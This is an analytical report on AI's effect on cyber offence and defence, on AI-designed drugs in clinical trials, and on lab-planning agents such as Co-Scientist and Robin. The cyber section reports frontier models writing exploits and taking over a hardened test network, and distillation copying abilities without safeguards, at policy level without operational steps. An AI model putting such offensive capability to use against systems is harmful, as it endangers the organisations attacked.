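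These are mostly the companies' own figures, and Palo Alto's counts patches rather than attacks prevented. They are still good evidence that the number of fixes depends on who is responsible for the code. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Glasswing, which is far larger.

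OpenAI's Daybreak programme has put more emphasis on patches since its expansion began in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes models that found critical flaws in major browsers, network equipment and the operating systems FreeBSD and Linux, then wrote fixes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) covers the open-source part of the programme, in which engineers work with the security firm Trail of Bits to check findings before maintainers get them. In August, OpenAI extended access to security companies that protect other organisations (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

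OpenAI also reports that its researchers used Daybreak Red, the version for advanced security research, to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that together defeated one of the engine's protections. Daybreak's approach addresses the right bottleneck, but its results are harder to judge than Glasswing's. OpenAI does not appear to publish a running count of flaws found, confirmed, reported and patched, and individual examples don't show how often the approach works.

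An earlier contest shows how much easier patching is when no maintainer has to approve the patch. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their automated systems searched real open-source programs with planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, about 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. A patch scored if it passed the contest's tests, whereas a maintainer must also decide whether it breaks something else, fits the program's design and is worth supporting for years.

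### The case that AI favours attackers

The argument has four premises.

1. AI finds flaws much faster than people did.
2. Attackers can turn those flaws into working exploits sooner.
3. Organisations install patches slowly.
4. Attackers soon get models as good as the ones defenders have.

If all four are true, attackers will have more usable flaws at any given moment, and more time to use each one.

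Attackers may also find AI easier to use than defenders do, according to David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that an attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive actions often have no such signal, and they take place on live systems. A bad patch can shut down a company as thoroughly as an intruder would, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

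This argument is strong for running a network but weaker for searching code, where a defender looking for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker. The asymmetry begins after a flaw is found, when someone has to install the fix.

There is very good evidence that AI finds flaws faster. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws in real programs, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A rise in patches is evidence that defenders are finding more flaws, but nobody has a comparable count of the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

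OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that the models can write exploits, but it is less clear that attackers now exploit flaws sooner after publication. In Heaton's data, the median gap between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation is 272 days.

| Time from publication to confirmed exploitation | Share of exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 12.9% |
| 1 to 7 days | 10.6% |
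| 8 to 30 days | 7.1% |
| 31 to 365 days | 22.6% |
| More than a year | 46.9% |

The median probably overstates the delay. The American government began its list only in late 2021, so any flaw from 2015 has a gap of at least six years, even if criminals used it the week it appeared. The data also cover many years before capable agents existed, so they can't be used to detect a recent change. Nearly a quarter of exploited flaws came under attack within a week even without much help from AI, so AI could have shortened the delay for those only slightly.

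AI could also widen the set of flaws worth exploiting. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks in Microsoft's data concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws. If attackers skip the others because writing an exploit takes scarce expert time, AI that reduces that time should spread attacks over more flaws, but it won't if they skip them because most flaws give an attacker nothing useful.

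### How slowly patches spread

Organisations install patches slowly. A Moody's study found that even flaws known to be under attack take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). In data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*).

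The Detectify figure covers only flaws that are still open, so it sounds worse than it is. A firm that learns of ten serious flaws a month, fixes nine within days and never fixes the tenth would have 36 open flaws after three years. Of these, 33 (92%) would be more than 90 days old, even though the firm had fixed nine-tenths of its flaws promptly. Moody's median of 87 days is better evidence of slowness, and that is a long time to leave open a flaw that attackers are already using.

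A simple model shows how the speed of exploits and the speed of patching interact. Suppose a vendor publishes a patch on day 0, and half of the remaining unpatched machines install it every $m$ days. If attackers have a working exploit on day $x$, the average machine is exposed to it for

$$E = \frac{m}{\ln 2}\times 2^{-x/m}$$

days. The second factor is the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit arrives, and the first is how much longer those machines take on average. All the numbers below are illustrative, apart from the 87 days borrowed from Moody's.

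| Exploit arrives after | Half of machines patched after | Unpatched when exploit arrives | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 days | 37% | 11 days |
| 5 days | 21 days | 85% | 26 days |
| 1 day | 21 days | 97% | 29 days |
| 5 days | 10.5 days | 72% | 11 days |
| 5 days | 2 days | 18% | half a day |
| 30 days | 87 days | 79% | 99 days |
| 5 days | 87 days | 96% | 121 days |

If AI cuts the time to an exploit from 30 days to 5, exposure more than doubles for organisations that patch in about three weeks. They would have to halve their patching time to return to their earlier level of exposure. For organisations that take 87 days to patch, exposure rises by only 22%, because they were already exposed for months. So fairly careful organisations, whose three-week schedule used to be good enough, have the most to lose from faster exploits.

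If attackers speed up further, from five days to one, it makes little difference, because most machines are still unpatched on day five. Once attackers are that fast, the outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly defenders deploy patches. Lohn and Jackson (2022) reached a similar result using mathematical models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They found that automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders, but that deploying patches faster could matter more than either.

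The model leaves out a good deal. An exposed machine may not be broken into, because a firewall or an alert security team can protect it even without the patch. The model also starts on the day of the patch, so it excludes zero-days. It treats all machines alike, although browsers and phones often update themselves within days while a hospital scanner may never get the patch.

### How long a lead lasts

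Early access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers get an equally capable model. Open-weight models are the easiest to measure, because after release nobody can withdraw them, monitor their users or keep the safeguards in place. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

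AISI treats the seven-month result as weaker evidence because there are only a few ranges. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also did worse on the ranges than on short tasks, and scored below a closed model released seven months earlier. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on long operations than a single estimate of four to seven months suggests.

They are much cheaper, though, as AISI's comparison of advertised prices shows.

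| Model | One cyber-range run of 100 million tokens | Comparison on tasks both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 per task |

The per-task prices compare Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the tasks both could always do. Those are the easier tasks, so the ratio doesn't measure the price difference on difficult attacks. But an attacker with thousands of weakly defended targets mostly needs to do easy tasks cheaply.

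Governments have begun to test open-weight models sooner. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which OpenAI later used to test Astra. The assessment came out about a week before the weights were due to be released, which gave defenders little time to act on the result, but more than they would have had if testing had begun after the release.

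A later estimate is that open models lag closed ones by four to six months. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC used that figure in December to conclude that open models will probably match the latest closed ones in cyber ability during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so with that lag, open models would match it between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

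The same calculation is worrying for Glasswing because it implies that an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November, four to seven months after Anthropic announced it in April. By 2 November, only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported was known to have a patch. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, so attackers may have had to wait longer. Even so, a lead of a few months is far too short for volunteer maintainers to work through thousands of reports.

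Attackers don't always need to wait for a model as capable as the defenders'. In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, warns that this transfers the abilities without the safeguards.

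### The case for defenders

Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, is more optimistic than his colleague Chismon. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, he describes models that find flaws before an adversary does, including some in government systems that people would have needed weeks or months to find. A software maker can search its code before release, when a fix takes little work and customers don't have to install anything. It also usually has the source code and the original engineers, while an outsider may have neither.

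Defenders could also reduce the number of flaws left to exploit. If a program has a limited number, each fix permanently removes one and disables any exploit that relies on it. If a program gains ten new flaws a month and its makers remove 2% of the existing ones each month, the total settles at 500. If AI lets them remove 20% a month, it settles at 50. But AI also writes a growing share of the world's code, and if this led to ten times as many new flaws, the total would return to 500.

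Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together. They found that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance $q$ of finding any one of them. If defenders fix a share $f$ of the flaws they find in time, attackers have on average

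$$100\,q\,(1 - fq)$$

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix 80% | Defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 87 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers do best when each side finds half of the flaws. Beyond that point, further searching by both sides helps defenders, because they have already removed most of what an attacker would find. At an 80% fix rate, as in KIberblick's small project, this turning point comes later and attackers are left with about 20 flaws. At 12%, Glasswing's open-source rate so far, further searching never starts to help defenders. In this model, it can help them only if they fix more than half of what they find.

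Glasswing's true rate will rise as maintainers work through recent reports, so 12% is too pessimistic for the long run. The assumption that each side finds flaws independently is also doubtful, because attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same ones, which favours whichever side searches first. The number of duplicates Garrity counted in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which may be an early sign of this overlap. He counts the duplicates against the project, and they do waste maintainers' time. But if different searchers keep finding the same flaws, current models may be able to find fewer flaws in total than the headline numbers suggest.

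If both sides end up with comparable tools, software flaws may matter less to the balance. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI argues that the advantage would then shift to areas where people still make a difference, such as niche skills, operations against physical systems and insiders who betray their employer. States with large intelligence services are better placed than criminals in all of these.

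Some weaknesses lie in the mathematics of encryption rather than in a program's code, so a patch to one product doesn't remove them. On 30 November, Anthropic published results from an internal model, including a new quantum attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

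### Trend or jump?

Defenders' time to prepare also depends on how predictable progress is. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional committee in June that the latest models' cyber abilities follow a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a programming test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models then scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. He also points to zero-days found in open-source software. An AI system found one in 2024, a university team found 15 in spring 2025, and Google's agent had found about 20 by that summer.

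The programming scores support him, although a test capped at 100% cannot show a very large jump. The zero-day counts are less convincing, because a rise from 20 to thousands in under a year is hard to call a continuation, and the counts depend heavily on how much code someone pays to search. AISI describes the arrival of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has recorded. The Forum's members are six large technology companies that have reason to present progress as orderly. The best reading is that rapid progress was predictable, though its exact pace was not, and that was still a good reason to start patching earlier.

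In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, British officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. This is consistent with the earlier reports, because criminals can use AI for more of their attacks without exploiting more flaws overall.

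NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* came out on 1 December, after two models took over AISI's hardened network. KBY Technologies quotes it as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that the AISI result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

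The NCSC now treats any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can patch, and patch the rest within hours. The median time to patch in Moody's study was 87 days.

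## AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had full approval in the United States by October 2026. Two candidates are in late development. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with heavy use of computer simulation, has finished its large trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide whether to approve it in March 2027. Rentosertib, a lung drug for which AI proposed both the molecule and the part of the body it acts on, entered its last stage of trials in September 2026.

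Most drugs fail because they don't work in patients. AI has probably made it faster to design a molecule, but there is much less evidence that it has made drugs more likely to work.

### From target to approval

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, most often a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a compound that blocks or activates the target, then refine it into a preclinical candidate, a compound good enough for the safety tests that come before human trials. Getting from a target to the first human trial often takes three to six years, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's failures. Human trials then have three phases. The figures below are the FDA's, as AIAIAI.FYI reports them.

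| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

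Developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years on average from start to finish, according to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). Even the longest trials in the table add up to less than seven years, so discovery, official review and the gaps between trials take up the rest. Those gaps grew by three months in the latest annual data, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

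If 100 drugs enter phase 1, the FDA's rates imply that 70 pass phase 1, 23 pass phase 2 and about six pass phase 3. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) give the usual industry benchmark as 10%, and they think earlier estimates were biased. For ten drugs to succeed, about 43% of the 23 that reach phase 3 would have to win approval, so the FDA's phase 3 figure looks low. Either way, phase 2 eliminates the most drugs, about 47 of the original 100.

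Drugs that fail in phase 2 or phase 3 trials most often fail because they don't help patients. Arrowsmith (2011), cited in *Sources & Evidence*, attributed 51% of phase 2 failures and 66% of phase 3 failures to lack of efficacy. Safety accounted for 21% of the phase 3 failures.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and irreversibly reduces their function. The disease affects about five million people worldwide.

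Insilico Medicine used one AI system to analyse data on gene activity and choose a drug target, TNIK, an enzyme that passes on signals that lead to scarring. A second, generative system proposed molecules that would fit a pocket in the enzyme, and researchers tested them in the laboratory and in animals. The company's *AI Meets IPF* describes the target and the design as discovered "entirely using artificial intelligence", which understates the contribution of the researchers who did those tests.

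Insilico's scientists took about 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, according to their 2024 paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. That is fast, but the conventional figure of three to six years also includes the time from preclinical candidate to first human trial. Nobody ran the same search without AI, so any estimate of the time saved is a guess. The drug then went through a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, who tolerated it well.

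Phase 2a is a small, early version of phase 2. Doctors at Peking Union Medical College Hospital led the phase 2a trial of rentosertib and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, according to the hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025). They enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and randomly assigned them to four groups of roughly equal size. For 12 weeks, one group took a placebo and the others took rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The patients also stayed on their standard medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

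The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug passed. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports similar rates of side effects in all four groups, including the placebo group. Rarer side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The increase is striking because doctors normally hope only to slow the decline in this disease. Blood markers of scarring also fell.

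It is also fragile. Each group had about 18 patients, and lung measurements vary a lot from person to person. If the individual changes had a standard deviation of 180 mL, which is an assumption, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be

$$1.96 \times 180 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{18} + \frac{1}{18}} \approx 118 \text{ mL}$$

On that assumption, the observed difference of 119 mL is at the edge of what chance could produce, before allowing for 60 mg being the best of three doses. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug keeps working in a disease that progresses over years, let alone whether patients live longer. The trial mainly gave Insilico a good reason to run a larger one.

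Insilico announced the phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026 and the first patient's dose on 9 September (Insilico Medicine (2026)). The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. If half of them get the drug, each group will be about nine times as large as in phase 2a, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 39 mL. Even if every patient had started on the first day, they would not finish until September 2027. Recruitment takes time, so results are more likely in 2028 or later.

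Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico planned to skip phase 2b, the larger mid-stage trial that would normally confirm the drug's effect and settle the dose, and go straight to phase 3 in China. This could save a year or more, but the saving has nothing to do with AI. Any company could skip the trial if it accepted, as Insilico is doing, a higher risk of an expensive failure.

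### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein involved in psoriasis. The American company Nimbus designed it, and Takeda of Japan is now developing it. Nimbus used physics-based simulation, which calculates how tightly a molecule should bind to its target from the forces between atoms, and some machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI therefore treats the drug's status as AI-designed as disputed.

The clinical evidence for zasocitinib is far stronger than for rentosertib. Takeda has results from nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In one trial, the company compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu, a TYK2 drug that Bristol Myers Squibb already sells. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, and side effects were similar.

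This is good evidence that computation can help chemists make a better molecule for a target they already understand. But the hardest biological question was whether blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, and that had been answered before zasocitinib's large trials began, because Sotyktu had been on the market since 2022. Rentosertib is a test of whether AI can find a new target, and that question is still open.

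### Drugs that failed

Several AI-assisted drugs have already failed or lost their developers' support, for quite different reasons.

DSP-1181 is the clearest example of why AI shouldn't be judged by its speed in the laboratory. Its developers designed it quickly and it looked safe in phase 1, but they still dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions can reflect competition and business strategy as well as the molecule itself. Exscientia, a British company, stopped work on a drug that blocks the A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect. Exscientia's molecule may have been excellent, but that wouldn't have helped if the target was a poor choice.

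REC-994, from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, did reach patients but showed limited efficacy. VRG50635 is closer to rentosertib, because Verge Genomics used AI to identify it as a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. It did not get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Schrödinger's physics-based software helped to produce zasocitinib, which will probably be approved. The company halted SGR-2921, a cancer drug designed in a similar way, after two patients died, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

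| Drug | Outcome so far | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Beat a rival in phase 3 | Designing a better molecule for a known target |
| Rentosertib | Promising in 71 patients, now in phase 3 | Finding a new target, once phase 3 reports |
| DSP-1181 | Dropped after phase 1 | Fast design, which did not lead to a medicine |
| Exscientia's A2A drug | Stopped after a rival's results | The limits of a good molecule for a doubtful target |
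| REC-994 | Limited efficacy | The difficulty of predicting benefit in patients |

These drugs provide little evidence about long-horizon agents, because their developers started before capable agents existed. They used specialised models for particular steps, while scientists decided what to do next. Agents that propose experiments could do better or worse than those teams, but the first medicines from their work are years from phase 3. This year's trials therefore reflect the AI methods of roughly five to ten years ago.

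### Success rates by phase

Most claims about how AI-derived drugs perform still come from a 2024 study. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 molecules from companies built around AI had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded, compared with historical estimates of 40% to 65%. The success rate in phase 2 was about 40%. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group, which carried out the analysis, judged the net effect positive but modest.

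*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests a natural explanation for this pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule itself, including whether it is safe and how the body processes it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has shown no clear advantage there.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review led by Andreas Bender, gives AI less credit for the phase 1 results because most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A conventional team that made equally cautious choices might have done just as well.

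The choice of baseline matters too. An 88% success rate is 48 percentage points above a baseline of 40%, but only 18 above the FDA's 70%. The same problem affects phase 2. Some treat a 40% success rate as normal, but PitchBook, a financial data company, puts the industry average at 29% and so treats 40% as an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

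Too few trials have been completed to show whether AI-designed drugs have a higher success rate than the benchmark of 29%. PitchBook counted 10 completed trials, and four successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Researchers would need about 140 completed phase 2 programmes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40% from the benchmark.

The newest comparison, from the IQVIA Institute, a research group within a large clinical-trials company, partly addresses the baseline problem. It compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than their peers'. The two groups did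 about equally well in phase 2, and too few had finished phase 3 to analyse.

The equal phase 2 success rates suggest that AI is not just pushing weak drugs through phase 1, since more of them should then have failed in phase 2. But Roland describes the group as "relatively small" without giving its size, and success rates across the whole industry did not change. The IQVIA result makes a real phase 1 advantage seem more likely than it did in 2024, though it doesn't rule out that AI companies simply pick easier targets.

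Researchers also have to decide which drugs to count, because there is no agreed minimum use of AI for calling a drug "AI-designed". AI can suggest a target, design a molecule, predict how the body will handle it or choose which patients to treat. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, and found that most had used it to design a molecule for a known target. Only a handful had used it both to suggest the target and to design the molecule, as Insilico did.

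In a small sample, the success rate can depend heavily on which drugs count as AI-designed. Suppose that four of 10 drugs succeed in phase 2, and researchers then include two borderline cases. The rate rises from 40% to 50% if both of those drugs succeeded and falls to 33% if both failed.

Claims to be first also depend on the definition of an AI-designed drug. Insilico calls its trial the first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. But IntuitionLabs notes that Generate:Biomedicines started a phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an antibody it engineered with AI, on 3 December 2025, nine months before Insilico treated the first patient in its trial.

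### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose that a drug takes 12 years from start to finish, and AI makes a three-year design stage ten times faster. The whole path then takes

$$12 - 3 + \frac{3}{10} = 9.3 \text{ years}$$

Designing drugs ten times faster would shorten the whole development path by 22%, and patients would get each successful drug 2.7 years sooner. That gain is well worth having, but nine out of ten drugs that entered trials would still fail. Further progress in design could save less than four more months, because the path would still take nine years even if design were instantaneous.

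Now suppose that AI doesn't change how long drug development takes but raises the chance that a drug entering trials wins approval from 10% to 20%. Companies would need to test an average of five drugs per approval instead of ten. The cost per approved drug, which includes the cost of the failures, would fall sharply.

Smaller improvements also multiply across phases. Szalay, writing for the OECD, estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step (from 30% to 24%, for example) would halve the cost of a project. The FDA's figures support an effect of about that size. Using the midpoint for phase 3, the three-phase success rate would rise from 6.4% to

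$$0.76 \times 0.464 \times 0.42 \approx 14.8\%$$

or 2.3 times as high. Most of that gain comes from phases 2 and 3. Phase 1 has little left to give, because even a perfect pass rate would increase approvals by only 43% if later rates stayed the same.

Bender's team came to a similar conclusion in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages, and found that success around phase 2 mattered most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because that is where the data are. Scientists know of more than a million such molecules but have only thousands of marketed drugs. The supplement to the paper, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), also says that the search for a binding molecule considers only some of the properties a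 drug needs.

Optimists can reply that cheap design gives companies many more attempts. This works only if the attempts can fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a target really drives a disease and, if it does, each molecule has a one in three chance of becoming a drug. A single molecule then has a 10% chance of success. Ten molecules aimed at that target have a combined chance of

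$$0.3 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 29\%$$

and no number of extra molecules can raise it above 30%. Ten molecules aimed at ten different targets, with the same odds for each, would have a 65% chance of producing at least one drug. Companies have been moving the other way. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved only 37 targets, according to Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro and whom Shaywitz quotes. She fears that AI is making excellent keys for the wrong locks.

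Even with the right target, a drug can fail in phase 2 because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the trial enrols the wrong patients. AI could help with both problems. But more candidates need more trials, and trials need money and patients. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. If companies can afford to test only 100 drugs a year, ten times as many candidates will produce more medicines only if AI also helps to choose the 100 most likely to work.

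AI can shorten some of the work around a trial, such as finding patients and drafting documents for regulators. It can't speed up the disease itself, so doctors must still wait to see whether a drug has slowed its progress. Better early signs of benefit could shorten trials, but researchers first need years of trial data to show that those signs predict how patients eventually fare. Industry-wide figures show no acceleration so far. IQVIA found that end-to-end development took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade, and Primack and Rychlewski (2026) concluded in September that AI is not yet driving drug development.

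### The United States and China

China is now a leading source of new medicines by some measures. In 2025, drug companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide, and 30 of them (38%) launched only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute. Citeline, which tracks the industry, finds that more new drugs now reach the market first in China than in the United States. Deals between Chinese and foreign companies also reached a record. In a typical licensing deal, a foreign company pays for the right to develop and sell a Chinese company's drug outside China, so the record suggests that foreign buyers think the drugs are good.

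However, American companies started more clinical trials in 2025 than in 2024, while Chinese companies started fewer. One year is a short period, and none of these totals counts AI-designed drugs separately.

National shares are hard to interpret because a single drug can involve several countries. Insilico issues announcements from Massachusetts, is listed in Hong Kong and ran its key trial in China. Zasocitinib was discovered in the United States and belongs to a Japanese company.

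The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, warned in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) that China was moving quickly towards dominance and that the United States might not recover if it fell behind. It called for at least $15 billion of government spending over five years. Part of its concern is that relying on a rival for essential medicines gives that rival leverage in a crisis.

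A new medicine benefits rival countries too. If the Chinese drug rentosertib works, it will help American patients as much as Chinese ones, which is not a loss to the United States. In cyber operations, by contrast, one side's successful break-in harms the other.

The objection is right about most medicines, but it doesn't rebut the point about dependence. The owner of a drug gets the profits and can decide who receives scarce supplies, which would matter greatly in a pandemic. That power depends mainly on factories, stockpiles and the ability to run trials quickly, and AI that designs molecules provides none of these. If design tools become cheap and widely available, both countries will have plenty of candidates, and the advantage will go to whichever can test and manufacture them faster.

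## AI agents that plan laboratory experiments

The AI-designed drugs now in trials came from specialised models that each handled one step of drug discovery. Newer systems use language models to read the literature, propose a treatment, criticise the proposal and choose the next experiment. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two of them, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse.

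Both systems have picked drugs that had the intended effect on cells in a laboratory, so the evidence comes from a realistic exercise, not just a test score. There is much less evidence that they pick better drugs than a good scientist would. The drugs still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Dividing the work

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist writes the goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent splits it into tasks for the other agents. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that the Robin system needs only the name of a disease to begin.

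| Job | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A generation agent drafts hypotheses from the literature | The main program suggests disease mechanisms, experiments and drugs |
| Criticise | A reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer | An agent called Falcon reports on each drug's strengths and limitations |
| Rank | A ranking agent compares ideas two at a time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares ideas two at a time |
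| Improve | An evolution agent rewrites the leading ideas | The main program makes new proposals after each round of results |
| Analyse laboratory data | People | An agent called Finch |
| Choose what to test and run the experiments | People | People |

Most of the self-checking happens in the ranking step, before any laboratory work. Co-Scientist compares ideas with one another and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of its best ideas rose the longer it ran. But the judge is also a language model, so the later ideas may be better or may only suit the judge better.

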